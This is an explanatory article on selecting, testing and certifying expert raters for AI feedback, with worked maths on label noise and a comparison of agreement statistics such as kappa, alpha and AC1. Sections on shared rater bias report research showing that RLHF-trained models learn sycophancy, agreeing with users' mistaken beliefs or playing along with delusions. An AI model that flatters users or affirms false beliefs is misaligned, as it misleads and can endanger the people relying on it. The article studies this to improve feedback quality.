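# Screening and Certifying Human Raters for High-Stakes AI Feedback

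## What do expert raters do, and how do their errors reach the model?

AI developers pay human raters to compare, grade, label or correct the outputs of AI models. Developers use these judgements to train models and to decide whether a trained model is safe enough to release. Any careful reader can do some of this work, but when an output concerns a drug dose, a contract or a software flaw, developers hire expert raters, who have professional training in the field. Screening means testing raters before they start. Certification is a formal decision, based on a test, that a person may rate a defined kind of task for a defined time. Fields such as chest X-ray reading and essay scoring have certified human judges for decades.

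The main training method that relies on raters is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model first learns to predict text. Raters then judge samples of its output, and the developer uses their judgements to train a second model, the reward model, to score any response. Further training pushes the language model towards responses that score well. Raters never see most of those responses, but mistakes in their original judgements still affect the scores through the reward model.

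### The four main jobs

In a comparison task, the rater reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) represents each comparison as a prompt, two responses and a label of 1 or 0. The label is the only part of the rater's judgment that the training data records. Comparisons are also used to test finished models. For *ResidencyRL* (2026), clinicians compared a baseline model with a version trained in simulated clinical encounters, on 97 cases, without knowing which was which. The trained version had a win rate of 75.3% on the appropriateness of its management plans, but the clinicians saw no significant difference in factual accuracy.

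Grading against a rubric, a written list of criteria, breaks the judgement into smaller pieces. In HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of medical test conversations, a physician reads a conversation, a model's response and one criterion, then marks the criterion as met or not met. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 such marks by 186 physicians. The typical case had two graders, and the graders disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

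In safety labelling, raters choose a category instead of giving a grade. Four mental health professionals labelled the data for *CRADLE Bench* (2025), a test of crisis detection. They had to distinguish passive from active suicidal thoughts and ongoing from past events.

Raters also write the answer that the model should have given, or edit the better of two responses. The developer then trains the model to imitate the result (supervised fine-tuning). Errors reach the model most directly this way, because it is trained to copy the text that contains them.

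### One message, three routes

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a project in which more than 170 clinicians wrote ideal responses, rated the safety of responses and compared models. In one sample conversation, a frightened user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts and inserting new ones. OpenAI wants the model to take the fear seriously without affirming the belief.

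Suppose a psychiatrist sees two draft replies to this message. Reply A gently denies that any aircraft can insert thoughts, offers a way to calm down and suggests calling someone. Reply B is warmer and goes along with the belief. The psychiatrist is in a hurry and picks B.

If the choice goes into a reward model, training raises B's score relative to A's, along with the scores of replies that resemble B. The language model then drifts towards playing along with other users' delusions. The *QuarkMed Medical Foundation Model Technical Report* (2025) describes a medical model whose reward model was trained partly on human preference labels.

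A safety classifier is a separate program that reads a conversation and flags danger. Ash, the mental health chatbot in *Beyond Simulations* (2026), has one that checks for signs of suicide or self-injury and shows the user crisis resources when it confirms a risk. Developers can use expert labels to train a classifier or to test one. In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026), licensed psychologists labelled each turn of a set of conversations as safe, self-harm risk or harm to others, and the researchers measured their classifier against those labels. If a psychologist wrongly labels a risky message as safe, the classifier is marked correct for missing the risk and wrong for catching it.

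Finally, rater errors can affect the decision to release a model. If every rater were too lenient in the same way, an unsafe model would look ready. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses for OpenAI and found 39% fewer undesired responses from the new GPT-5 model than from GPT-4o in difficult mental health conversations. Agreement between the experts ranged from 71% to 77%. OpenAI also worked with its clinicians on tests that it runs on new models before release.

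### Agreeing and being wrong

Reliability is how consistently different raters, or one rater on two occasions, rate the same items. Validity is how well the ratings measure what they are meant to measure, such as whether the advice is safe. Agreement statistics such as kappa and the intraclass correlation measure reliability, and even a perfect value cannot establish validity.

If a rubric's criterion is "states a dose for the drug", two physicians will both mark it as met whether the dose is right or a hundred times too high. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested for this kind of gap by inserting one clinically relevant error into each of a set of model answers to medical questions, then scoring both versions with the benchmark's own rubric. In one example, a hundredfold dose error barely changed the score. Across the paper's HealthBench sample, the probability that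 the original outscored the altered version, counting a tie as half, was 0.599, where 0.5 means no discrimination. Clinicians who reviewed some of the pairs agreed strongly that dosage errors could change a patient's diagnosis or management, but the rubrics detected these errors poorly.

The graders in that study were language models, so it tests the rubrics more than human raters. But when Farrow and colleagues repeated the HealthBench grading with two further models, a tie remained the most common result for every grader. Changing the grader did not make up for what the checklist leaves out, and a physician who marks only the listed criteria would have the same problem.

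People can also overlook errors for reasons other than the rubric. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) compares annotators' work with the labels that medical experts settled on in adjudication, a set procedure for resolving disputed ratings. Eight medical experts had found only 12% of the medical errors, while six students had found 22% and six AI researchers 37%. The groups did not all cover the same passages, so the ranking deserves some caution, but 12% is very low regardless. Raters who flag almost nothing will agree with one another on nearly every passage, even if they are missing most of the errors.

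### Random mistakes

The usual way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each response a quality r and makes the chance of preferring A to B a logistic function of the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two responses are equally good, the probability of preferring either one is 0.5. The equation can also be solved for the difference in quality, which equals the log-odds of the preference, ln(p / (1 − p)). If careful raters prefer A with probability p = 0.9, the difference is ln(0.9 / 0.1), or about 2.20. Training a reward model amounts to finding the scores that best fit the recorded choices.

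Now let a share e of the labels flip at random. A recorded vote for A is either a true vote for A that survived, with probability (1 − e)p, or a vote for B that flipped, with probability e(1 − p). The sum is

observed preference = (1 − 2e)p + e

With p = 0.9 and e = 0.2, the observed preference is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.2 = 0.74. Because the flips are not marked in the data, the reward model infers a gap of ln(0.74 / 0.26), or 1.05, about half the true one. A rater need not be grossly incompetent to have a flip rate of 0.2. In one of the models of rater effort in Liu and colleagues, a rater judges carefully with probability θ and otherwise tosses a coin, so e = (1 − θ) / 2. A rater who guesses on 40% of items and is careful on the rest therefore has a flip rate of 0.2.

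The damage is uneven. With e = 0.2:

| True preference for A | True gap (log-odds) | Observed preference | Inferred gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.79 | 1.35 |

The flips don't change the order of the responses as long as e is below one half, because any preference above one half stays above it. They shrink large gaps the most, since no observed preference can exceed 1 − e, here 0.8, and so no inferred gap can exceed 1.39. This is bad for safety, because a response that nearly every careful expert would reject looks only moderately worse than a good one. More labels will not raise this limit, though they will settle the order of two close responses. Near-ties need about 2.8 times as many labels as they would without the flips.

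Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, measured the effect on trained reward models by randomly swapping labels in HH-RLHF, a public set of human comparisons from Anthropic. Swapping 16% of labels halved the average score gap between preferred and rejected responses for a small model, while a larger model required 33%. Swapping 10% of labels lowered the small model's accuracy, the share of test pairs it puts in the right order, by only 0.9 percentage points. The formula predicts this small drop because accuracy depends only on which response scores higher.

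The lost gap still matters when the reward model is used to choose responses. Wu had a language model write 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, then used the corrupted reward models to pick the best. The more labels Wu had swapped, the less this selection improved the responses, as scored by a reward model trained on the unswapped data. With 50% of the labels swapped, selection was no better than choosing at random, even though the corrupted model's own scores kept rising as it had more responses to choose from. Both reward models were small by current standards and the original labels were already noisy, so the exact thresholds may not carry over to commercial systems.

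In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), replacing 25% of training labels with random ones lowered accuracy on a standard test of reward models only from 0.843 to 0.804. The effect looks milder but is consistent with the earlier results. Half of random labels are right by chance, so the replacement flips only about one label in eight, and the test again checks only how the model orders responses.

It is harder to estimate e in practice. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts the noise in HH-RLHF at 39%. If that is right, the gap would shrink from 2.20 to 0.36, but such a high estimate probably counts some honest differences of taste as mistakes. Real mistakes are also unlikely to be spread evenly across pairs. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians agree on clearly good and clearly bad responses and split on the borderline ones. When Wu swapped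 the 30% of pairs with the narrowest gaps, the small reward model reversed its preference on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% when the swapped pairs were the 30% with the widest gaps. An average error rate can hide this difference because it doesn't show which pairs were mislabeled.

### Mistakes that raters share

Random flips are independent, so a majority vote can correct many of them. If three raters each flip a label with probability 0.2, their majority is wrong only about 10% of the time. This calculation doesn't hold when raters share a bias, because they then tend to make the same errors.

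Suppose a cautious answer is better than a confident one by 2.20, but every rater likes a confident tone and unknowingly adds 3 to the confident answer's score. The gap becomes −0.80, and raters choose the cautious answer only 31% of the time. Ten thousand more labels would estimate that 31% very precisely, but the reward model would then accurately learn the raters' preference for the worse answer.

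*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses how one rater bias, a preference for responses that agree with a user's mistaken belief, reaches the model. The paper assumes unlimited data, which removes random noise, but the bias still enters the learned reward and further training makes it worse. In the paper's idealised version, training multiplies each response's probability by an amount that grows exponentially with its reward, so if agreeing responses earn higher rewards on average, the model agrees more often than before.

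Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models score agreement with a user's error above correction. They took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored them with the models. For roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. On those prompts, picking the top-scoring response from a larger pool made agreement with the error more frequent. The experiment does not trace this bias to particular raters, and flaws in the reward models may account for part of it.

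Experts may have leanings of their own. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists differed from one another in consistent directions. Averaging their ratings produces a compromise that may match none of their views. A leaning shared by a whole profession would be harder to notice, because it would not make raters disagree.

### When feedback is high-stakes

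Feedback is high-stakes when errors in it can do serious harm, lay raters cannot spot those errors, and a few experts supply much of the signal.

The harm can be severe even where the relevant conversations are rare. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, which is a large number of people because ChatGPT has so many users.

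Lay raters do badly here because a wrong answer from a language model reads as well as a right one. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues had four physicians judge the accuracy of a language model's medical answers, then showed participants those answers and others written by doctors. Participants rated the inaccurate AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers, and said they would be inclined to follow them. Newer models make fewer mistakes than the old one used in the study, but the weakness lies in the readers. Crowd raters can also misjudge tone. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), experts judged some replies to troubled people dismissive, and in 48% of those conversations at least one crowd rater saw validation or understanding instead.

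The work therefore falls to a small number of specialists. Jafari and colleagues cite earlier findings that around 1,000 well-chosen examples, which a handful of people can label, can be enough to fine-tune a model for a specialised task. For *CRADLE Bench*, two annotators labelled each item in the first three of ten rounds. After that, one expert labelled each item alone, and a senior psychologist reviewed the ambiguous cases. If four experts share such work equally, one expert's blind spot can affect a quarter of the labels, and an item that the expert wrongly finds easy may never be reviewed.

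Having a second expert judge every item could catch errors, but *DeepFact* (2026) describes this as impractical for the claims in long AI-written research reports, because so few people know each subject well enough. Its PhD-level specialists worked alone on reports in fields where they had published, and judged 60.8% of the hidden test claims correctly.

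## Do credentials, experience and training make a good rater?

When a few specialists supply most of the labels in a field, the quality of the labels depends heavily on how the developer finds those specialists. Developers and their contractors usually start with credentials, such as degrees, licences and years in a profession, and some then add a test. Evidence from software, medicine and peer review suggests that the test deserves more weight. Among people with the right qualification, seniority and further training are poor predictors of who judges accurately.

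### How developers hire

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI hired experts to write tasks for a benchmark that compares AI models with professionals in 44 occupations. The experts needed at least four years in their occupation and a CV that showed recognition, promotion and management responsibility. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. OpenAI took fewer than 10% of applicants, and the experts averaged 14 years of experience.

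Those rules cover the people who wrote the tasks. The paper describes the graders only as additional experts in the same occupations. They ranked unlabelled pieces of work, some by professionals and some by models, and spent over an hour on each comparison on average.

OpenAI scored a preference for the model as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a preference for the human as 0. Agreement between two graders was 1 minus the gap between their scores, so a win and a tie counted as half agreement. Agreement averaged 70.8%, compared with the 50% expected if both graders had chosen between win and loss by coin toss. OpenAI also asked other experts to re-rate GPT-5 work that had lost to the human version, and they preferred the model's version in 23% of their ratings.

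The graders may have been competent despite disagreeing this much. They often weighed structure, style and format as well as correctness, and reasonable people can differ over which of two sound documents is better. Agreement was higher for weaker models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's, so grading today's much stronger models is probably harder than it was for GDPval's graders in 2025.

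OpenAI first selected people by their CVs, then chose reviewers based on the tasks they submitted. Its researchers read the tasks, picked out the people who consistently wrote good ones and trained them to check everyone else's work.

Wang, Jung and colleagues (2025) hired less experienced people for *ProfBench*, an Nvidia benchmark of reports in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting. A contractor supplied people with a PhD, an MBA or equivalent work experience. Each then had to pass a test of subject knowledge and of the annotation task, including how they handled ambiguity and detail. The 38 who took part averaged 5.24 years of work after their highest degree. Although these people had passed the test, reviewers marked 41.4% of their first-draft grading criteria as needing improvement.

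Two further experts in the same field repeated 1,127 of the ProfBench judgements, and agreement reached a kappa of 0.912. GDPval's graders agreed far less. Hiring is unlikely to be the main reason for the difference, because ProfBench asked whether a response met one specific criterion, while GDPval asked which of several whole documents was best.

ByteDance's *Xpertbench* (2026) screened its experts with a trial of the work itself. Everyone in the pool had at least three years of practical experience, and together they held 183 legal qualifications and 163 medical licences. Candidates sat an examination in their field, then completed a trial task under the same instructions as the real work. At least one senior annotator reviewed the result, and either sent substandard work back for revision or rejected it. A trial like this tests the job directly, provided the task matches the job, since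 someone who writes a good legal problem may still grade other people's answers carelessly.

*Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) selected 52 AI experts, mainly by credentials, to judge how far current systems could automate various work tasks. Experts qualified by studying for a PhD in a relevant area, holding a computer science PhD with relevant expertise, or working hands-on with such systems in industry. At least two experts rated each task, with extra reviews to keep their ratings close. Even so, Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.539 for what AI could do and 0.511 for how much human involvement the task needed. Some of that disagreement surely arose because the questions have no settled answers.

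### Interviews run by AI

Firms that supply experts to AI developers hire on a scale that makes human interviews expensive. One of them, the start-up Mercor, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Its chief executive, Brendan Foody, said in Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work* that the company began by automating CV review, interviews and hiring decisions.

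凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese article whose title means "their new job is teaching AI to replace them", describes one applicant's experience. Katya, a former journalist who had moved into content marketing, had a video interview with Melvin, an AI with a male voice and no face, which asked specific questions about her CV. A few weeks later Mercor offered her work if she signed a contract, passed a background check and installed monitoring software. When that project ended abruptly, she received a second offer, for work that included judging a chatbot's tone and how well it followed instructions. The induction meeting began 45 minutes after she signed, on a Sunday evening.

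An AI interviewer can at least score an interview much as a person would. In *Better Together* (2025), a study of AI interviews for junior technical jobs, an independent expert scored 60 randomly chosen recorded interviews and agreed with the AI on 96.1% of skill classifications. But the researchers did not observe long-term job performance. The expert and the AI judged the same recordings, so both could be wrong about a candidate who talked well about a skill but lacked it.

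*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI hiring systems, draws the same distinction, noting that a fluent conversation can reward a communication style unrelated to the job. *When AI Should Not Decide* (2026) acknowledges a similar limit in its own experiments. Its rubrics assessed the evidence in candidates' answers, with no independent check of professional competence, and a single family of AI models wrote both the synthetic answers and most of the reference labels.

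The gap is wide for raters because their work is mostly silent reading. A physician who explains sepsis well on camera may still skim the ninth response of the afternoon and miss a wrong dose. In the same conversation, Foody said it is incredibly difficult to tell from a LinkedIn profile whether someone will perform well, and agreed that the cleanest test is to give candidates a project and grade it.

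Foody would also let candidates use AI tools during the test, since they will have them at work. That makes sense for hiring programmers, but less for hiring raters on a project like ProfBench, which banned language models at every stage. If a candidate passes with a model's help, the developer still doesn't know whether the candidate can catch that model's mistakes.

### Does experience improve accuracy?

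Software security allows a fairly clean test of this question because researchers can give every reviewer the same flawed program. For a Berkeley dissertation, *Towards Evidence-Based Assessment of Factors Contributing to the Introduction and Detection*, researchers hired 30 people to review the code of a small web application by hand. It had seven known flaws, including ones that let an attacker run scripts in a visitor's browser or commands on the database. Nobody found all seven. Reviewers' performance varied widely and did not correlate with experience or education.

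With only thirty people and one application, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit from experience. Still, a developer who had hired the most experienced of these reviewers would have had no reason to expect better reviews.

How a task is presented can also matter. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues ran an online experiment with 146 participants, 105 of whom had at least three years of professional experience. They tested whether participants could spot a common flaw in code, a failure to check what users type in. Participants were more likely to detect it when the code made a possible attack visible. So some of a rater's apparent lack of skill may come from a lack of prompting, which the developer can fix with better instructions.

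Medicine has a much larger literature. *Systematic Review* (Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai, 2005) covers 62 evaluations of how physicians' knowledge or quality of care varied with their years in practice. Performance fell with experience on every outcome measured in 32 of them, and rose on every outcome in only one. Most of the rest found either no association or a decline on some outcomes.

The most likely explanation is that medical knowledge goes out of date. Many of the studies measured whether doctors followed current standards, and a doctor who trained decades ago learned different ones. A physician rater who grades a model's advice against an outdated guideline will confidently mark correct advice as wrong.

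Later studies are less one-sided. In *Knowledge of Medical Education on Maternal and Child Primary-Care Among Physicians*, doctors who were under 35, or who had less than ten years in their community health service, scored better on knowledge than older or more experienced colleagues. But in *WHO Safe Surgery Checklist for Cesarean Section (CS) Delivery*, a study of physicians in Rwanda, those with more than ten years of experience had 24 times the odds of good practice compared with those who had under five. An odds ratio that large is probably imprecise, though experience plausibly helps with a routine that doctors repeat in the operating theatre. A 2021 review, *Physicians' clinical experience and its association with healthcare quality*, describes the evidence as conflicting.

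Treating patients is also a different job from judging text. *Physician characteristics associated with proper assessment of overstated conclusions in research abstracts* is a closer match because it had physicians assess abstracts of medical studies. Older physicians did worse. Physicians who had led research were better at spotting conclusions that went beyond the data, but they tended to be too critical of sound abstracts.

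Research experience may therefore have made these physicians stricter as well as more perceptive. Similarly, the code reviewers who reported more real flaws also reported more false ones. A developer who counts only the errors a candidate catches will favour candidates who object to everything, so the test needs to include sound responses as well as flawed ones.

### When non-experts match specialists

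Some narrow tasks don't require professional training. In a 2024 study of lung ultrasound by Duggan, Jin and colleagues, users of a crowdsourcing platform sorted short clips into three categories according to bright vertical streaks called B-lines. Six experts labelled the reference clips. The users practised on 195 of these clips and then sorted 198 new ones.

The crowd's combined labels matched the reference on 87.9% of the test clips, while individual experts averaged 85.0%, a difference small enough to be chance. This comparison favors the experts, because each expert's vote helped set the reference. With that vote removed, the experts' average fell to 80.8%, against 87.4% for the crowd.

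The crowd also had the advantage of pooling many opinions on each clip, while each expert worked alone. A panel of experts would have beaten its average member too. It helped that the task had three possible answers and a visual pattern that people could learn from examples. Experts still had to label the practice clips before anyone could learn from them.

Judging a model's advice on chest pain is harder to teach this way. The danger may be a question the model failed to ask, and a rater needs medical knowledge to notice that it is missing. Shekar and colleagues found that lay readers trusted inaccurate medical answers about as much as doctors' answers. Selected non-experts could reasonably take over narrow checks, such as whether a response mentions emergency services, leaving experts more time for the rest.

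### Selecting and training peer reviewers

Peer review, in which researchers judge each other's papers before publication, is the best-studied case of choosing people to evaluate expert writing. Journals have kept records of their reviewers for decades, and some have run experiments on them. Like raters, reviewers have to find what is wrong with fluent, plausible text.

In 2007 Callaham and Tercier asked whether a journal could predict who would review well. They surveyed 306 experienced reviewers at an emergency medicine journal about their training and careers, then compared the answers with editors' scores for 2,856 of their reviews. Neither academic rank nor formal training in statistics or critical appraisal predicted better reviews, and neither did having led a funded research project. Reviewers did better if they worked at a university-run hospital or had finished their training less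 than ten years earlier, but these effects were weak.

The outcome was the editors' opinion of each review, and editors may like a tidy, courteous report that misses a serious mistake. Some of those credentials might therefore still predict how many errors a reviewer finds. But the result does show that a journal could not have used them to pick the reviewers its own editors valued.

In a randomised trial published in 2004, Schroter and colleagues tested whether training helped *BMJ* reviewers find more errors. They divided about 600 reviewers into a control group, a group that attended a workshop and a group that studied training materials on their own. The reviewers assessed papers into which the researchers had inserted nine major errors. After training, reviewers in both trained groups found about three errors on average, compared with 2.13 in the control group. Six months later the benefit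 was no longer apparent.

Training helped a little, for a while, but trained reviewers still missed two-thirds of the serious errors. The two trained groups also recommended rejection more often (84% and 92%, against 76% in the control group). Since every paper was badly flawed, the trial cannot show whether training made reviewers more discerning or just harsher.

Short training right before a project is probably still worthwhile, because it can explain the project's rubric and difficult cases. A course completed last year is much weaker evidence that someone will rate well. The BMJ trial gives developers a reason to retest raters some months after they qualify, rather than assume they have retained their training.

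Stelmakh and colleagues tried selecting reviewers by the quality of their work. Large machine learning conferences need thousands of reviewers and do not have enough experienced ones, so the researchers recruited 134 junior candidates who would not normally have qualified to review for the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning. Each candidate wrote a trial review of a real paper, and the organisers invited the 52 who did best to review for the conference. Senior members of the programme committee judged the new reviewers' conference reviews to be at least as good as those of the regular reviewers.

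The newcomers had volunteered for extra work, which suggests enthusiasm, and they received guidance during the conference. Both probably helped them, and the experiment cannot separate these effects from the effect of the trial review. The participants also had advanced training in the field, so the experiment is better evidence about seniority than about subject knowledge. Still, the regular reviewers' better credentials did not give them an advantage.

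### One case predicts little about the next

A trial task can also mislead, because people who do well on one case often do badly on another. Elstein, Shulman and Sprafka watched physicians work through simulated patients, expecting to find a general skill of diagnosis. They reported in *Medical Problem Solving* (1978) that a doctor's performance on one case was a poor predictor of performance on the next. Medical educators call this case specificity. Later studies of clinical examinations commonly found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between scores on two cases.

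If scores on different cases have a correlation of 0.2 and follow a bell curve, only 56% of the candidates who score in the top half on one case will do so on the next, compared with 50% by chance. A candidate who does very well on one trial task may simply have met a familiar problem. If candidates are scored on the average of ten cases, and then on ten more, about 75% of the top half will stay there.

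The usual explanation is that diagnosis depends heavily on knowledge of the particular disease, and doctors know some diseases better than others. A specialty is therefore a rather coarse guide for hiring. Psychiatrists treat psychosis, eating disorders, addiction and dementia, and one who is excellent at judging replies to a suicidal teenager may be mediocre at judging replies to a user with delusions. A developer who needs both skills should test for each, and be ready to approve a rater for only one.

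ProfBench partly avoided the problem by having its annotators write tasks that drew on their own expertise. The experts who later repeated some of the judgements were matched only by broad field, such as PhD-level chemistry. Even close matching does not guarantee accurate judgements, since the specialists in *DeepFact* made many mistakes in fields where they had published.

Case specificity probably applies less to a rater's habits than to a rater's knowledge. The psychiatrists Jafari and colleagues studied differed from each other in consistent directions, and a tendency to be strict or lenient can show up across many kinds of case. A fairly short test might reveal that a candidate is too lenient. Finding gaps in the candidate's knowledge takes more questions, spread over all the subjects the work will cover.

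### What a licence is good for

These findings don't justify ignoring credentials, because nearly all the studies compare qualified people with one another. They show that people with 20 years of practice do no better than people with five, or that professors review no better than lecturers, but they leave out people who never trained in the field.

Credentials also look weak in such studies for a statistical reason. Suppose a score for credentials has a correlation of 0.6 with rating accuracy among all applicants, and both follow a bell curve. If the developer hires only the top tenth by credentials, the correlation among those hired drops to about 0.29, because their credentials now differ so little. A score that helped the developer select accurate raters can therefore be a weak predictor of accuracy among the people hired.

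A medical licence works in a similar way. Doctors must pass examinations and complete supervised training to get one, which rules out extreme ignorance. A licensed physician will almost certainly know, for example, that a hundredfold overdose is dangerous. But the licence is a single threshold, and it does not rank the doctors who meet it or show whether they read carefully. The medical experts who missed most of the errors in *Beyond Majority Vote* probably had the knowledge to recognise many of them.

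Licensing also brings accountability. A regulator can discipline a doctor or lawyer for misconduct, so licence holders have more to lose than an anonymous contractor. It is less clear how far this accountability extends to rating work. A careless rating harms no identifiable patient, and Katya's managers never told her whose model she was helping to train. The threat of discipline could only deter careless rating if the developer recorded who made each judgement and confirmed that the licence holder did the rating personally.

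A licence check is cheap and spares the developer from testing thousands of people who could not do the work. Requiring a licence is sensible where a mistake could injure someone. The best available evidence for choosing among licensed applicants is how each performs on a varied sample of the actual rating task.

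## How is agreement between raters measured, and what do the numbers mean?

After a trial task, the developer has to decide whether the candidate's ratings are any good. If the task has a reference answer, the developer can count mistakes. Much expert work has no reference answer, so developers compare raters with one another. Several statistics measure how much raters agree, and they can give very different values for the same ratings.

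### Percent agreement, kappa and alpha

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same rating. It is easy to understand and works for any set of categories, but it also counts agreement that happens by luck. Two raters who choose between two ratings by tossing a coin will agree on about half of the items.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this luck:

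κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement that chance alone would produce. If one rater calls a share a of the responses unsafe and the other a share b, and they judge independently of each other, then

Pe = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level and negative for anything worse. It suits two raters who sort the same items into categories. Fleiss's kappa extends it to more than two raters, and weighted kappa, for ordered scales, penalizes small disagreements less than large ones.

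Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − Do / De

Do is the observed disagreement, and De is the disagreement expected if all the ratings were pooled and paired at random. The analyst chooses how to measure the distance between two ratings. With unordered categories, every mismatch counts as 1. With numerical scores, the usual distance is the squared difference, so a 1 against a 3 counts four times as much as a 1 against a 2. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, so it is convenient when each expert sees only part of the data.

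### When harm is rare

Suppose two doctors review the same 100 responses and each flags five as unsafe, with no overlap. They agree that 90 responses are safe and disagree about ten, so percent agreement is 90%. Chance agreement is 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about −0.05.

Now suppose they agree that 45 responses are safe and 45 are unsafe, and each doctor flags five of the ten disputed responses. Agreement is again 90%, but each doctor now flags half the responses, so chance agreement is only 0.5 and kappa is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

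In the rare-harm case, 90% is the lowest agreement possible, because two doctors who flag five responses each can disagree on at most ten. A developer who saw only the 90% would think the safety labels were reliable, even though the two doctors never flagged the same response.

Calculating agreement separately for each category exposes the problem. For "unsafe", it is 2u / (2u + d), where u is the number of responses both doctors flag and d is the number only one flags. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* recommends reporting these figures beside kappa. In its example, agreement between examiners was 94% on the common category but only 22% on the rare one.

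The table gives the results for both pairs of doctors, including two alternatives to kappa.

| Statistic | Five flags each, none shared | 45 both safe, 45 both unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.05 | 0.80 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | −0.05 | 0.80 |
| Prevalence-adjusted kappa | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Agreement on "unsafe" | 0% | 90% |
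| Agreement on "safe" | 95% | 90% |

### Do the alternatives to kappa help?

Critics of kappa reasonably object that it depends on how common each label is, as well as on how accurate the raters are. Suppose two doctors each mislabel 5% of safe responses and 5% of unsafe ones, and their errors are independent. Their kappa is 0.81 if half the responses are unsafe, but 0.45 if only 5% are. A difference in kappa between two datasets can therefore be due more to the datasets than to the raters.

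Prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) removes this dependence by fixing chance agreement at one half. With two categories it is 2Po − 1, which is just percent agreement (Po) on a different scale. In *Measuring agreement between decision support reminders*, which compares two computer systems that remind doctors about care, one reminder had a kappa of 0.10 and a PABAK of 0.85. *Virtual audits of the urban streetscape* objects that PABAK ignores real variation in how common each category is and assumes that neither rater uses a category more often than the other rater does. It recommends reporting PABAK alongside kappa.

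The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed a different correction, AC1. Gwet assumed that raters are sure about some items and toss a coin over the rest, so that lucky agreement can arise only on items where at least one rater is guessing. Nobody can observe how often that happens. Gwet estimated it from how evenly the raters use the two categories, which gives

AC1 = (Po − γ) / (1 − γ), where γ = 2π(1 − π)

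and π is the average share of responses that the two raters flag. When flags are rare, γ is close to zero and AC1 makes almost no correction.

Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, point out that γ is also the probability that two independent raters with the same flagging rate would *disagree*. For a given percent agreement, AC1 therefore rises as one category becomes rarer, while kappa falls. AC1 can come close to 1 even when two sets of ratings are unrelated. The doctors who never flagged the same response have an AC1 of 0.89, which is higher than the AC1 of the pair who agreed on 45 unsafe responses.

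Statisticians still disagree about this, and some prefer AC1 to kappa. For safety labels, though, the objection seems decisive. When only 5% of responses are unsafe, half the flags from each of the doctors with 5% error rates are false alarms, because mistakes on the many safe responses are as numerous as correct flags on the few unsafe ones. The low kappa of 0.45 fairly reflects how little a flag from one of these doctors means by itself.

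Kappa can also rise when raters differ in how often they use a category, a problem Feinstein and Cicchetti described in 1990. Suppose two raters agree on 60 of 100 items. If one flags 60 items and the other flags 70, kappa is 0.13, but if the other flags only 30, it is 0.26. The second pair scores higher only because raters whose flagging rates differ that much would agree less often by chance. Publishing the full table of counts avoids both problems, since readers can then calculate whichever statistic they trust.

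### Ten physicians and five models

*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) shows how these choices affect real ratings. Ten physicians marked five language models' answers to the same 200 medical questions. They worked independently, with no norming session, and could abstain if they lacked the expertise to judge. Across all pairs of physicians, agreement averaged 84.1%, kappa 0.612, PABAK 0.682 and alpha 0.598.

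In this study, the rare category was "correct". Physicians accepted only 13.6% of the answers from the weakest model, Gemma 3 4B. They agreed with each other on 89.1% of its answers, compared with 82.9% for a larger model, Gemma 3 27B, but kappa was lower for the smaller model (0.618 versus 0.656). These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 71% agreement on the smaller model's answers, because nearly all of them were wrong, and about 50% on the larger model's.

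The agreement figures leave out every pair of ratings in which a physician abstained. The typical physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. The published figures therefore underrepresent hard questions, and they are probably somewhat higher than they would have been if every physician had been forced to choose.

### Numerical scores

For scores on a scale, such as empathy from 1 to 5, the usual statistic is the intraclass correlation (ICC). For a single rater, it is

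ICC = item variance / (item variance + rater variance + residual variance)

Item variance comes from real differences between responses, and rater variance comes from some raters being stricter than others. The residual covers everything else, including carelessness and differences of opinion about particular responses.

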